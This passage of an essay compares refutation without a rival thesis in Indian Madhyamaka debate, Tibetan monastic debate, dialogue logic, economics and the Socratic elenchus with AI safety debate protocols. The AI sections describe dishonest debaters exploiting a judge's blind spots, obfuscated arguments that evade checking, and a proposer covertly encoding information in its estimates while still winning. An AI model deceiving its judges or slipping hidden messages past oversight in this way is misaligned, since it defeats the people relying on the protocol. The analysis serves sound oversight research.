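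Nyāya writers mostly discussed the missing counter-proof together with the permitted tricks, because they classed *vitaṇḍā* as a form of disputation. But a debater can omit a counter-proof without using tricks. Keating, drawing on work by Andrew Nicholson, mentions the philosopher Sānātani, whose view is known from an eleventh-century commentary by Udayana. Sānātani accepted that people could seek the truth together even if one of them didn't state the contrary position. Of the Nyāya proposals, this is the closest to a debate between a proposer and an honest critic.

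### Buddhapālita's argument

Nāgārjuna's followers, the Mādhyamikas, disagreed about what a refuter must prove. Nāgārjuna begins his main work by saying that nothing arises from itself, from something else, from both or without a cause. Around 500 CE, Buddhapālita defended the first of these denials in a commentary. His opponents belonged to the Sāṅkhya school, which held that an effect already exists in its cause. On their view, a pot is present in the clay before the potter starts work, and it "arises" when it becomes manifest.

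Buddhapālita's argument is only two sentences long. MacDonald (2015), in *In Clear Words*, translates it as part of a later commentary by Candrakīrti, whose explanation helps to fill in the steps:

1. If a thing arises from itself, it must exist before it arises.
2. If it already exists, there is no point in its arising.
3. If it arises although it already exists, it will never stop arising.
4. The Sāṅkhyas do not accept that things arise again once they have arisen, or that they go on arising without end.
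5. The Sāṅkhyas therefore cannot hold that things arise from themselves.

This is a prasaṅga, and Buddhapālita does not say how things do arise.

Bhāviveka, a Mādhyamika of the sixth century, accepted Buddhapālita's conclusion but thought his argument defective. He complained that it gave no reason or example and left the Sāṅkhyas' objections unanswered. He also thought that the argument, when reversed, committed Buddhapālita to a thesis that Nāgārjuna denied. Candrakīrti defended Buddhapālita in the seventh century. Tibetan scholars later divided the Mādhyamikas into Svātantrikas, who followed Bhāviveka in using independent (*svatantra*) inferences, and Prāsaṅgikas, who followed Candrakīrti in relying on prasaṅgas. Neither man used these names for himself.

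### The missing reason and example

Bhāviveka wanted a proof in the form that the Buddhist logician Dignāga had recently made standard, with a thesis, a reason and an example. His own proof was that ultimately the sense faculties do not arise from themselves, because they already exist, as consciousness does. He chose consciousness as the example because his opponents, the Sāṅkhyas, held that it is eternal and therefore exists without ever arising.

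Candrakīrti answers that a sensible Sāṅkhya will give up the claim once he sees that it contradicts the school's other beliefs. An opponent too shameless to do that won't be persuaded by a reason and an example either, and Candrakīrti says "we do not debate with a madman". He says that Bhāviveka has shown only his own fondness for inference.

Candrakīrti also uses one of Dignāga's rules against Bhāviveka. The rule is that people who want others to be as certain of a claim as they are should present the reasoning that convinced them. By this rule, the Sāṅkhyas have to prove their claim that things arise from themselves, whereas Buddhapālita has only asked them to explain it.

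He then shows that Buddhapālita's words contain a reason and an example after all. The Sanskrit text, which Yoshimizu (2013) quotes in *Reasoning-for-others in Candrakīrti’s Madhyamaka thought*, uses the case of a pot. A pot standing in front of us does not need to arise again, and if the pot already exists in the lump of clay, it does not need to arise there either.

It makes no difference to a listener whether an argument has the form Dignāga prescribed. But the remark about madmen leaves out listeners who are not party to the debate. They may be sane and still not see why an existing thing has no need to arise. The example of the pot makes the reason clear, so Bhāviveka was right that Buddhapālita's two sentences lacked something useful. Candrakīrti was also right that a critic could supply it without proposing a rival theory.

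### The Sāṅkhyas' objections

Candrakīrti has the Sāṅkhyas attack Bhāviveka's proof by asking what "from themselves" means. If Bhāviveka is denying that a finished effect, such as a pot, produces itself again, the Sāṅkhyas agree, as everyone does, so he has proved nothing new. If he is denying that a thing which exists only in its cause can arise, his reason, "because they already exist", counts against him, because on the Sāṅkhya view only what already exists in its cause can arise.

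Bhāviveka had considered and dismissed this objection, saying that he denied arising from self without distinguishing between the two cases. Candrakīrti replies on Buddhapālita's behalf that the objection applies only to someone who has offered "because they already exist" as his own reason. Buddhapālita had not put forward an independent inference, so he had nothing to answer.

That may settle what Buddhapālita owed under the rules of debate, but it doesn't help a listener judge his refutation. The Sāṅkhyas can use their distinction against the prasaṅga as well as against Bhāviveka's proof. If the pot exists in the clay in an unmanifest form, then making it manifest has an obvious point, since nobody can carry water in a lump of clay, and it ends when the pot is finished, so steps 2 and 3 would both fail. A listener who hears this reply but no answer to it cannot tell whether the refutation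 has succeeded. The same would happen if a critic called line 2 false, the proposer gave an explanation, and the critic said nothing more.

Of Bhāviveka's three complaints, this one has most to do with whether a listener reaches the truth. Yet a refuter can meet it without a theory of how things arise. He could ask whether the pot's manifestation also existed in the clay beforehand. If it did, the potter had nothing left to do. If it did not, something that did not exist before has come into being, which the Sāṅkhyas deny. The refuter has to defend steps 2 and 3 for as long as the other side disputes them, but supporting an objection in this way is much less than proving a counter-thesis.

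### The reversed consequence

Buddhapālita says that things do not arise from themselves because such arising would be pointless and endless. Bhāviveka thinks this argument implies its reverse, that things arise from something else because their arising has a point and comes to an end. But Nāgārjuna also denies that things arise from something else, so on this reading Buddhapālita would be contradicting the text he is explaining.

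A little logic shows how much Bhāviveka has added. Let *S* stand for "things arise from themselves" and *P* for "their arising is pointless". Buddhapālita relies on

*S* → *P*,

which is equivalent to

not-*P* → not-*S*.

If arising has a point, things do not arise from themselves. To reach Bhāviveka's version, Buddhapālita would have to assert for himself that arising has a point, and mean "from something else" when he says "not from themselves".

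Candrakīrti denies both. He says the reversed statement concerns only the Sāṅkhyas, because the Mādhyamikas have no thesis of their own, and he quotes Nāgārjuna's verse to that effect. He insists that "not from themselves" is a bare denial. He adds that words are not like constables with clubs and ropes, and cannot force a speaker to mean more than he intends.

Candrakīrti has the better argument. If the Sāṅkhyas hold both *S* and not-*P*, Buddhapālita can point out that the two are inconsistent, whatever he himself believes about *P*. In any case, the complaint is almost entirely about Buddhapālita's own consistency. Even if he secretly believed that things arise from something else, and so contradicted Nāgārjuna, steps 1 to 3 would be just as good or bad, and a listener could still use them. The danger, as with Jayanta's implied counter-position, is that a listener might hear "not from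 themselves" and conclude "from something else". A refuter can prevent this by saying plainly what he is not claiming, as Candrakīrti does.

### Whose premises an argument may use

Bhāviveka's demand for independent inference also raises the question of who must accept the premises. Yoshimizu explains that Dignāga required both parties to accept the subject of a proof and its reason, and the speaker to really hold the thesis. These rules were hard for a Mādhyamika to follow, because someone who thinks that nothing has own-being cannot readily accept the sense faculties as the Sāṅkhyas understand them.

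Bhāviveka's solution was to argue at the level of everyday usage. Both sides talk about eyes and ears, which gives them enough common ground to argue about whether eyes and ears arise from themselves without first settling what they ultimately are. Most later Indian Mādhyamikas sided with him.

Candrakīrti thought that a Mādhyamika could not share a subject with such opponents even in everyday terms. Bhāviveka's proof, then, failed by Dignāga's standard, because Bhāviveka did not accept the thing it was about. Candrakīrti himself used prasaṅgas. When he wanted something closer to a formal proof, he used inferences whose parts only the opponent had to accept. When someone asked what means of knowledge made him certain that things do not arise, he answered that the Mādhyamikas have neither certainty nor the lack of it, and so need no means of knowledge. He says that the wise use reasoning that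 ordinary people already accept to wake them up.

This suits a conversation between two people, one of whom holds all the premises. It works less well for a judge who is not a Sāṅkhya. If every premise comes from the Sāṅkhyas and the critic vouches for none of them, that judge may have no reason to believe any of them. Bhāviveka's rule commits the speaker to his own premises, so the judge can hold him to them. But it requires only that the two debaters agree on the premises, which may still be false. The judge needs a premise that he or she can check. Candrakīrti's best example provides one, since anyone who looks at a finished pot can see that nobody needs to make it again.

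## The view that refutation is enough when every step can be checked

The first two views concern what the critic must provide, while the third is mainly about the rules of the debate. If the rules make the proposer commit to small steps that the judge can test one at a time, the critic only has to say which step is wrong, without offering a thesis or a lengthy proof. Two formats that predate AI debate already work partly this way.

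### Tibetan monastic debate

In the debates that Tibetan monks use for training, only the Defender holds a thesis. The Challenger tries to show that this thesis leads to problems. In the Geluk school, a Defender who loses must take off his hat, and if he doesn't, the Challenger may grab it.

The Asia Society's *Tibetan Buddhist Debate* explains that a debater who states a full proof, such as "sound is impermanent because it is a product", makes a kind of promise that the argument is true. But most of the arguments heard in these debates are consequences of the Defender's own statements, much like Nāgārjuna's prasaṅgas, and the Challenger does not promise that they are true. The Defender has only a few set replies. "The reason is not established" denies the stated premise. "There is no pervasion" denies the unstated general rule that links the premise to the conclusion. "I accept it" accepts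 the whole argument.

Suppose the Defender says that sound is permanent. The Challenger replies, "It follows that sound is not a product, because it is permanent." If the Defender answers that the reason is not established, he takes back his own thesis. If he answers that there is no pervasion, he implies that some permanent things are products, and the Challenger can ask for an example. If he accepts the consequence, he must hold that nothing produces sound, which the Challenger can refute by clapping his hands to make a sound.

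Each answer leaves a smaller claim to argue about, and the Challenger never has to say what sound is. But the Defender aims to answer consistently, and someone whose false beliefs fit together can do that. The Challenger can expose such a Defender only if the questions lead to something everyone present can check for themselves, like the clap.

### Lorenzen's dialogue games

Around 1960, the German logicians Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz turned logic into a debate of this kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* describes a game in which a proponent asserts a formula and an opponent attacks it in a way that depends on its form. The proponent then defends the formula or attacks something the opponent has said. They alternate until one has no move left and loses.

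The form of a statement determines how a player can attack it. A player attacks "A or B" by asking which of the two the other player means, and attacks "if A then B" by asserting A and waiting for the other player to assert B. A player attacks "not A" by asserting A, and the other player has no direct defence. The proponent may assert a simple statement, such as "it is raining", only if the opponent has already asserted it.

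Suppose the proponent defends the formula "if it is raining or snowing, then it is raining". The opponent asserts that it is raining or snowing, and the proponent asks which. If the opponent carelessly says "raining", the proponent repeats it and wins. If the opponent says "snowing", the proponent has no winning reply. The opponent can therefore always win, so the formula is not valid. The opponent concedes a few statements but never defends a view about the weather.

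A proponent can lose a game even when defending a valid formula, such as "if it is raining, then it is raining or it is not snowing". The opponent asserts that it is raining and later asks the proponent which half of the conclusion it means. The proponent can win by answering "raining", which the opponent has already granted. If it answers "not snowing", the opponent asserts that it is snowing, and the proponent loses because it has no reply left. One game therefore proves little about whether a formula is valid. The central result, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic*, is that a formula is valid if and only if the proponent has a *winning strategy*, meaning a way to win whatever the opponent does. Completeness and soundness in AI debate are similar guarantees about what an honest player can achieve.

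The judge of these games does little more than check that each move is legal, but the rules determine what counts as valid. Suppose the proponent claims "it is raining or it is not raining". The proponent cannot start with "raining", because the opponent has not said so, and chooses "not raining". The opponent attacks by asserting that it is raining. If the rules allow the proponent to change its answer, it now says "raining" and wins, as classical logic requires. Under the stricter rules of intuitionistic logic, where asserting an "or" statement requires being able to prove one of its halves, the proponent may not change its answer and loses. The games also cover only claims that are true because of their form, so finding out whether it is in fact raining requires observation.

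### Debate with cross-examination

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras describe a debate protocol they designed, in which someone checks only one step of a procedure. Everyone agrees beforehand on the procedure, which answers a yes-or-no question. Some steps may be mechanical and others may call for human judgement. The proposer claims that the procedure ends in "yes", and the critic disputes this.

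1. The proposer writes out the whole computation, one line for each step.
2. The critic names one line that it says is wrong, and the earlier lines that this line depends on.
3. The judge reads only those lines and checks whether the named line follows. If it does, the proposer wins. If it does not, the critic wins.

For a short example, suppose the question is whether the string 10110110 contains an even number of 1s. The procedure is to start with "even", read the digits from left to right, switch between "even" and "odd" at every 1, and change nothing at a 0. The string has five 1s, so the right answer is no. A dishonest proposer who wants the answer yes might write this:

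| Line | Digit | Correct value | Proposer's value | Does it follow from the line before? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | odd | odd | yes |
| 2 | 0 | odd | odd | yes |
| 3 | 1 | even | even | yes |
| 4 | 1 | odd | odd | yes |
| 5 | 0 | odd | odd | yes |
| 6 | 1 | even | even | yes |
| 7 | 1 | odd | even | no |
| 8 | 0 | odd | even | yes |

The critic says "line 7". The judge looks at the seventh digit and at lines 6 and 7, sees that a 1 should have changed "even" to "odd", and rejects the claim without counting anything. The critic has to find the line where the error came in. Line 8 is false too, but it follows from line 7, so a critic who named line 8 would lose.

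To prove completeness, suppose the proposer's claim is true. An honest proposer runs the procedure and writes down exactly what happens, so every line follows from the lines it depends on. Whichever line the critic names, the judge will find it correct, so the proposer wins against every critic, including one with unlimited computing power.

For soundness, suppose the claim is false, so the correct computation ends in "no". The proposer's version has to end in "yes", so it must differ from the correct one somewhere. All the lines before the first difference are correct, and given those lines the procedure allows only one value for the next. The proposer has written a different value, so that line does not follow. An honest critic can find it by running the procedure and comparing the two versions. When the critic names the line, the judge will reject it, so the proposer loses whatever it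 writes.

Each debater needs to run the procedure only once. The judge checks one step and consults human judgement at most once, however long the computation is. Under the "cross-examination" rule, the judge and the debaters can question separate copies of each debater, which cannot see what the other copies have said. With language models, this only requires removing earlier messages from the model's input. The judge may also read only selected parts of the debate.

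Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also give a protocol without cross-examination. Each round halves the disputed part of the computation, as in the count of primes, and the proposer states what the computer's memory should contain at the midpoint. A computation of a million steps takes about 20 rounds. In each round the critic contributes only one bit, but the judge has to read a full snapshot of the memory.

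Computer scientists have known for decades how a weak judge can check the work of a single powerful prover without a critic, but their methods rely on precise mathematical definitions of the task. The main theorems behind these methods become false if the computation can consult a black box, and human judgement is a black box for these purposes. Making two provers compete avoids this problem.

The procedure can check a solution instead of working one out from scratch. The proposer first produces the solution, such as a legal contract, and then a long argument that it does what the client wants. The procedure consists of the steps a careful reader would take to check that argument, but the judge reads only a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract is. An answer counts as "correct" here if people would approve it after going through every step with great care. The debate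 saves them that work, but it cannot correct mistakes they would still make after taking that care.

### When people disagree about a step

A line of arithmetic is right or wrong, but people often disagree about whether a step in ordinary reasoning is acceptable. A second protocol in the same paper treats each human judgement as a probability. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The plan is to collect the published studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and combine their results. Whether a study has a "clear flaw" is a matter of opinion, so the debaters handle that step as follows.

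1. The proposer estimates how likely a person is to say that the study has a clear flaw, for example 3/4.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two and keep the part after the decimal point. If the result is no more than 3/4, they record "yes" and leave the study out. Otherwise they record "no".
3. The critic may stop the debate. If it does not, they go on to the next step.

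Adding the two numbers in step 2 prevents either side from choosing the outcome, because the sum is random as long as one of the numbers is. If the critic stops the debate, the judge puts the latest question to many people. The proposer wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 3/4, and the critic wins otherwise. If the critic never stops the debate, the judge adopts the answer the last step gives, so the proposer can lose even when nobody has objected.

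Stopping the debate is close to the least that a critic can do. It amounts to saying that the latest estimate is wrong, without saying what the right probability is or even whether the proposer's figure is too high or too low. The critic is still committed to that claim, because it loses if people's answers support the estimate.

The difficulty is that the judge has to allow some margin of error, and a proposer could use up the margin at every step. Over a long computation, many tiny errors might change the answer. The protocol therefore needs the procedure to be stable. Let *O* be the true pattern of human judgements and *O*′ any other pattern. Write *P*(*O*) for the probability that the procedure ends in "yes" when judgements follow *O*, and *D* for the largest difference between *O* and *O*′ on any single judgement. The condition is that for some number *K*,

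|*P*(*O*) − *P*(*O*′)| < *K* × *D*.

If *K* is small, slightly wrong judgements can only make the final answer slightly wrong. For an example of a large *K*, consider a procedure that gives a final yes only if 100 separate judgements are all yes. If each has a 99% chance of being yes, the final answer is yes 37% of the time. At 98% each, it is yes only 13% of the time. Lowering each chance by one percentage point lowers the chance of a final yes by 23 points, so *K* is at least 23. If the procedure went by the majority instead, the same change would make no noticeable difference.

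Li and colleagues consider such a restriction natural, since people should distrust any argument that relies on fuzzy judgements but fails if one of them is slightly off. However, it excludes many ordinary arguments, because a long chain of reasoning in which every step must hold has a large *K*.

The condition also affects the number of human judgements needed to settle a stopped debate, which grows with the square of *K* but doesn't depend on the length of the computation. This independence from length is the theorem's main attraction, though the constants are enormous. Even with *K* = 1, the paper's formula requires about 20 million answers to the one disputed question. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and a practical version would need much smaller ones.

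The guarantee is also weaker than in the version for clear-cut steps, because the procedure itself may go wrong. When the true answer is no, the procedure may return yes up to 1/3 of the time. The permitted inaccuracy adds at most 1/150, and sampling errors add 1/25 and 1/50, so the judge accepts a false claim at most 2/5 of the time.

After training, the debaters still argue, but no person takes part. Users trust the proposer's answer unless the critic stops the debate. If the critic does not stop it, users have evidence that the proposer followed the procedure.

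The margin of error leaves the proposer some freedom even when the verdict is right. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a proposer can shift its estimates slightly up or down to convey information about some other matter while still winning. It conveys little in each round, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They suggest giving the critic an extra test for estimates that lean the same way over many rounds, which reduces the proposer's freedom but does not eliminate it. A judge who wants only a verdict may not mind, but one who reads the debate to learn about the subject could get a slanted picture of it even if every statement is acceptable.

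### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* works out how many bits the judge must read to reach the right verdict. Its clearest example is a circuit, a network of simple gates that each take two bits and produce one. An AND gate gives 1 if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate gives 1 if at least one is. Everyone knows the layout of the circuit. The proposer claims that the circuit's final output is 0 for a particular input.

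The proposer writes down the output of every gate. The critic then points to a gate whose output does not follow from its two inputs. If the proposer has written 1 for the final gate, contradicting its own claim, the critic can point to that instead. The judge has to read the critic's message to know which gate it means. In a circuit with *s* gates, that takes log₂ *s* bits. The judge then reads the gate's output and its two inputs, which makes

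log₂ *s* + 3

bits in all. For a circuit with about a thousand gates, the judge reads 13 bits. For a million gates it is 23, and for a billion it is 33.

In an alternative game, the debaters start at the final gate and take turns choosing which input to follow back, until they reach a bit of the original input. The judge then has to read the whole path. For a circuit with a million gates and a thousand levels, the judge would read up to 1,001 bits, compared with 23 when the critic points at one gate. Pointing at one gate takes fewer bits because the proposer has to write out everything before the critic speaks.

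The judge cannot do much better than this. A judge who reads *b* bits, choosing each based on the ones before, can reach fewer than 2*ᵇ* different places across all possible sequences of choices. If the answer depends on all *n* input bits, the judge must be able to reach each of them, so *b* must be at least log₂ *n*. Letting the judge choose at random where to look, and err up to a third of the time, lowers this minimum by at most 3 bits.

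The paper's main theorem extends the trick to every problem that a debate of reasonable length can settle before a reasonably fast judge. The two sides first hold an ordinary debate, which may be very long. The proposer then writes out the computation the judge would have used to reach a verdict, and the critic points to one faulty gate in it. The judge checks only that gate and never reads the debate.

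According to the paper, an input of a million bits requires only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. This is somewhat too optimistic, because the theorem fixes the number only up to a constant factor. If the judge's computation needs as many gates as the square of the input's length, the formula gives 43 bits, which is still very few. More importantly, the theorem assumes debaters of unlimited power. It measures only the judge's effort, but in the circuit example the proposer may have to write out a billion values and the critic has to find the wrong one.

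A judge can also work with very little memory. *Probabilistic verifiers for asymmetric debates* (Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz, 2018) describes a debate in which the proposer writes out a computation over and over, and the critic writes only zeros until it wants to mark an error. A dishonest critic could make a correct step look wrong by marking two places that do not correspond, and the judge cannot remember positions well enough to notice. To guard against this, the judge tosses a number of coins that depends on where the marks are, which makes mismatched marks much more likely to lose the debate for the critic than to get the step examined. The rules therefore have to make the critic's accusation checkable as well as the proposer's steps.

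*Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026) improves on an earlier design by letting the critic concede a round. The proposer reports several readings at each step of a computation, and the judge secretly checks one of them. If the proposer lies about a reading that the judge isn't checking, the computation is spoiled and might never end. The critic can then concede, and a new round begins with a new secret choice. When the claim is false, the proposer would lose any round in which it was honest, so it has to lie in every round. If the judge checks one of four readings at random, a single lie goes undetected with probability 3/4, and after 17 rounds the chance that the proposer has never been caught is below 1%. The critic can therefore concede many rounds and still win.

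### When interested parties can refute any false claim

Economists reached a parallel result while studying people who want to influence a decision. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) consider a decision maker who knows nothing about the matter and hears from several informed speakers in turn. Each speaker has an interest in the outcome and can prove some things but not others. An earlier version, *Partial Provability in Communication Games*, gives trials, lobbying and political debates as examples.

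A decision maker can work out the whole truth from surprisingly little proof, even knowing nothing about what the speakers want or how they will behave except that their interests conflict. Whenever the decision maker is about to draw a wrong conclusion, one of the speakers stands to gain by correcting it.

But a speaker who wants to correct a false claim must also be able to do so. The claim has to be refutable, meaning that when it is false, someone has evidence that could not exist if it were true. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, use the same idea in their model of debate, where the true state of the world limits the arguments each side can make. For example, a shop can show a receipt for £300 only if it issued one.

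Suppose a plaintiff has lost £300 and asks a court for compensation. The judge does not know the true figure and adopts a rule: the plaintiff gets whatever he claims, unless the defendant refutes the claim, in which case he gets nothing. The defendant has records that would refute any claim above £300. The plaintiff would get nothing if he asked for £500, and only £200 if he asked for £200. His best choice is to ask for exactly £300, so the judge arrives at the right figure even though the defendant never names one. The defendant does not need to be able to refute a claim that is too low, because the plaintiff has no reason to make one.

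The example works because refutation is certain and a refuted plaintiff loses everything. If the defendant could find the records only half the time, a claim of £700 would bring in £350 on average, and the plaintiff would gain by exaggerating. Later economists dealt with such cases by adding payments. In *Direct Implementation with Evidence* (2021), a participant earns more by presenting evidence that refutes someone else's report. Anyone who can refute a lie will therefore do so, and nobody will tell a lie that another participant can refute. *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence* (2022) reaches a similar result when participants have the refuting evidence only some of the time.

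This view assumes that nobody can falsify the evidence. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) studies two equally informed rivals who can misreport the facts at a cost. If the cost is high enough to rule out misreporting, the decision maker can rely on them and always choose correctly. If it is lower, one would expect conflicting advice and some wrong decisions.

Economists assume that the evidence to refute a false claim exists, whereas the rules of debate with cross-examination make false claims refutable. A bare "yes" to a hard question may be impossible to refute before a judge, but if the proposer has to write out every line of the argument, the argument for a false "yes" must contain at least one line that the judge can see is wrong. A critic in an AI debate still has to find that line, while the refuter in economic models usually has the evidence from the start.

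### What the critic and the judge must be able to do

The soundness proof relies on a critic that can find the error. The honest critic does this by running the whole procedure, so it needs about as much computing power as an honest proposer. It cannot find the error in an obfuscated argument, which nobody could feasibly check, and researchers have designed later protocols for such arguments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out what an AI developer would have to show to rely on debate, lists the absence of obfuscated arguments as an assumption, alongside stability. Missing an error does more harm here than in many debates, because users take the critic's silence as a reason to trust the answer.

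The judge must also be able to check each step. This seems easy in the circuit example, since anyone can check an AND gate. But in a long mathematical proof, a line such as "the rest follows by standard methods" may hide more work than all the other lines together. The proposer therefore has to break its reasoning into steps that a person could check, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras acknowledge that very powerful systems may do computations that cannot be written out this way at a manageable length. If a correct answer came from such a computation, the critic would have no steps to examine and the judge would have no grounds for accepting the answer.

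Finally, the judge has to check the step correctly, not take the critic's word for it. The safety case sketch requires only that human input reward correct answers reliably enough over the questions that people judge. But average reliability can be misleading here, because the debaters choose which question the judge sees. Suppose a true claim rests on a thousand correct steps and the judge would misjudge one of them. If the judge checked a step at random, the claim would fail one time in a thousand. A dishonest critic that knows the judge's weakness can win every time by naming that step. A dishonest proposer can likewise try to place its false step where the judge will wrongly approve it. The protocol for uncertain judgements allows for disagreement among people, but it assumes their overall pattern of answers is correct. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open whether debate can still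 work if that pattern is wrong on some questions.

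## What a successful refutation proves

The three views disagree on five points: what a successful refutation proves, whether a critic can find the flaw in a false argument, whether judges check an objection or take it on trust, what critics learn to do when training rewards them for winning, and whether people will drop an answer before they hear a better one.

Scholars of Plato have argued for decades about what a refutation proves, because in Plato's early dialogues Socrates seems to do little except refute people. They call his practice the elenchus, after a Greek word for a test or refutation. Socrates says he doesn't know the answer to a question, asks someone who claims to know it, and keeps questioning them until their replies conflict with their original answer.

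In the *Laches*, Socrates asks two generals, Laches and Nicias, what courage is. Laches says that a courageous man stays at his post and does not run away. Socrates mentions the Scythian cavalry, who fight while retreating, and Laches tries again with "endurance of the soul". After Socrates points out that foolish endurance does harm, they settle on wise endurance. Socrates then gets Laches to agree to several more statements, so that he now holds all of these:

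1. Courage is wise endurance.
2. A man who dives into a well without any skill at diving is braver than a skilled diver who does the same.
3. The unskilled man's endurance is more foolish.
4. Foolish endurance is shameful and harmful.
5. Courage is noble.

If the unskilled diver is both braver and more foolish, courage can hardly be wise endurance. Courage would also be shameful, although Laches has said that it is noble. Laches admits that something has gone wrong. He feels that he knows what courage is but cannot put it into words.

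Socrates has shown that the five statements cannot all be true. If *p* is the definition and *q*, *r*, *s* and *t* are the other four, he has established

not-(*p* and *q* and *r* and *s* and *t*),

which means only that at least one of them is false. Laches gives up the definition, but he could have kept it and said that the unskilled diver is reckless, not brave. Nicias does something like this later in the dialogue. He defines courage as knowledge of what to fear and what to dare. Socrates observes that on this definition a lion cannot be courageous, and Laches protests that everyone thinks lions are. Nicias answers that animals are merely fearless and foolish, and that the same goes for small children. He saves his definition by rejecting what everyone else believes.

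### Vlastos's problem

In 1983 the classicist Gregory Vlastos named this "the problem of the elenchus". According to *Socratic philosophizing* (2020), Vlastos thought that Socrates claims to prove his opponent's thesis false. He based this reading mainly on a line in the *Gorgias* where Socrates asks whether he has not proved his own assertion true. But Socrates usually gives no reason to believe the premises. His opponent has only agreed to them, and could withdraw that agreement and keep the thesis.

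Vlastos's solution was that Socrates makes two large assumptions. One is that anyone who has a false moral belief also has true beliefs that contradict it. The other is that Socrates' own moral beliefs are consistent. Together they imply that all his moral beliefs are true, because a false one would contradict other beliefs he holds. Socrates believes the premises he uses, so they must be true and the opponent's thesis must be false. If the opponent takes back a premise, Socrates can find others among the opponent's beliefs that lead to the same result. Vlastos thought that Socrates made these assumptions because he had always managed to find a contradiction in other people's false views, and nobody had found one in his.

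Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith soon pointed out that experience of the elenchus could not support the assumption that false beliefs always come with true ones that contradict them. The elenchus shows that beliefs conflict, but confirming the assumption would require knowing which of them are true. Brickhouse and Smith also noted that consistent beliefs need not be true. "Socrates is married to Xanthippe" and "Socrates can fly" do not conflict, but only the first is true. This is also a difficulty for Donald Davidson's suggestion in *Plato's Philosopher* (London Review of Books) that Plato eventually returned to the elenchus as a way to reach truth through consistency.

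Richard Kraut denied that there was a problem. He argued that every proof starts from premises it does not prove, and that a proof is good if its premises are plausible enough. Vlastos conceded that only the *Gorgias* contains evidence for the assumption about false beliefs. He came to think that in the other dialogues Socrates picks premises so reasonable that there is little risk of anyone taking them back.

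Benson (2009), in *Socratic Method*, accepts that a proof can start from unproved premises, but only if they are more credible than the thesis it attacks. He argues that Socrates requires only that the other person believe a premise and know that he believes it. That person believes the thesis too, so Socrates has no ground for preferring the premises. He can show only that the person's beliefs are inconsistent. This still shows that the person lacks knowledge, since someone who knew what courage was would not contradict himself about it. By Benson's count, Socrates examines 21 people who have some claim to wisdom. None turns out to be wise, and only seven accept that they are ignorant.

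Kraut and Benson disagree about Socrates, but on both accounts the strength of a refutation depends on how credible its premises are. Suppose a judge thinks a thesis is as likely to be true as false, and a critic shows that it conflicts with three premises taken together. If the judge also gives each premise a probability of 0.5, independently of the others, the probability of the thesis drops only to 0.47. The same argument lowers it to 0.21 if each premise has a probability of 0.9, and to 0.03 if each has a probability of 0.99.

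An objection in arithmetic can be decisive when one about courage is not, partly because the judge can be more certain of its premises. A judge can be almost certain that 15 × 4 is 60, so 17 × 4 cannot be 58. But the claim that an unskilled diver is braver than a skilled one is about as doubtful as the definition of courage it is used to refute. A *prasaṅga* is just as weak before a judge who doubts its premises.

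Scientists face the same difficulty. *The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* traces the philosophical discussion of it to Pierre Duhem, a French physicist of the early twentieth century. A prediction normally depends on a theory together with many other assumptions. When the prediction fails, at least one of these must be false, but the failure alone does not show which. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, gave up the assumption that they knew of every planet, and found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, some astronomers looked for another planet, but there was none, because this time Newton's theory was wrong.

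### Testing a claim without knowing the subject

Benson's modest result is still useful. A proposer that contradicts itself does not know what it is talking about, even if its answer happens to be right, and a critic can show this without knowing the answer.

Aristotle thought that people who know nothing of a subject can still examine someone who claims to know it, and that everybody does so in a rough way. The questioner asks about things that anyone who had mastered the subject would know, but that people can also know without mastering it. A passenger who cannot fly a plane could ask a supposed pilot which instrument shows the altitude, and a wrong answer would expose an impostor. A right answer would not prove that the person can fly, because people who cannot fly may know it too.

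He also warned that such a questioner may prove something false, because an ignorant answerer may grant a false premise. *The Aristotelian elenchus* describes one reading on which he thought such a refutation shows at most that a person holds inconsistent views and therefore lacks knowledge, not that any particular view is false.

Refuting the claim itself can take expertise. Aristotle's example is a man who says that the side and the diagonal of a square are commensurate, meaning that some unit of length fits a whole number of times into both. Refuting him requires a proof that no such unit exists, which takes a geometer. A critic who says that line 2 of a calculation is false may need similar expertise, but a critic can catch the proposer giving two different values for line 2 without it. The judge can reject a claim that has been proved false, whereas the contradiction shows only that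 the proposer is unreliable, and the judge has to look elsewhere to find out whether the answer is right.

Zeno argued that motion is impossible. Aristotle says that a doctor should not use this argument to deny that a walk after dinner is good for people, because the argument is not about medicine. It would count equally against every walk, healthy or not, so it would not help a patient choose which walks to take.

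### Elimination

When a critic does show that an answer is false, the judge still has to decide what to believe instead. Suppose a plumber thinks that the water on a floor comes from the kitchen pipe with probability 0.5, the bathroom pipe with probability 0.3 or the boiler with probability 0.2, and that nothing else could have caused it. The plumber checks the kitchen pipe and finds it dry. The other two probabilities add up to 0.5, so dividing each by 0.5 gives the new ones:

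0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 for the bathroom pipe, and 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 for the boiler.

The bathroom pipe is now twice as likely as before to be the source of the leak, even though nobody has offered evidence for it. If the plumber then finds that pipe dry as well, the boiler must be leaking. Refutation alone can establish the right answer when the list of possible answers is complete.

The calculation changes if the list may be incomplete. Suppose the plumber reserves a probability of 0.2 for a cause nobody has thought of, which leaves 0.4 for the kitchen pipe, 0.24 for the bathroom pipe and 0.16 for the boiler. Ruling out the kitchen pipe raises the bathroom pipe to 0.4 and the unknown cause to 0.33. Ruling out the bathroom pipe too leaves the boiler at 0.44 and the unknown cause at 0.56. After two correct refutations, the water more likely than not comes from a source nobody has named, such as a hole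 in the roof. A plumber who had not allowed for an unknown cause would now be certain that the boiler was leaking.

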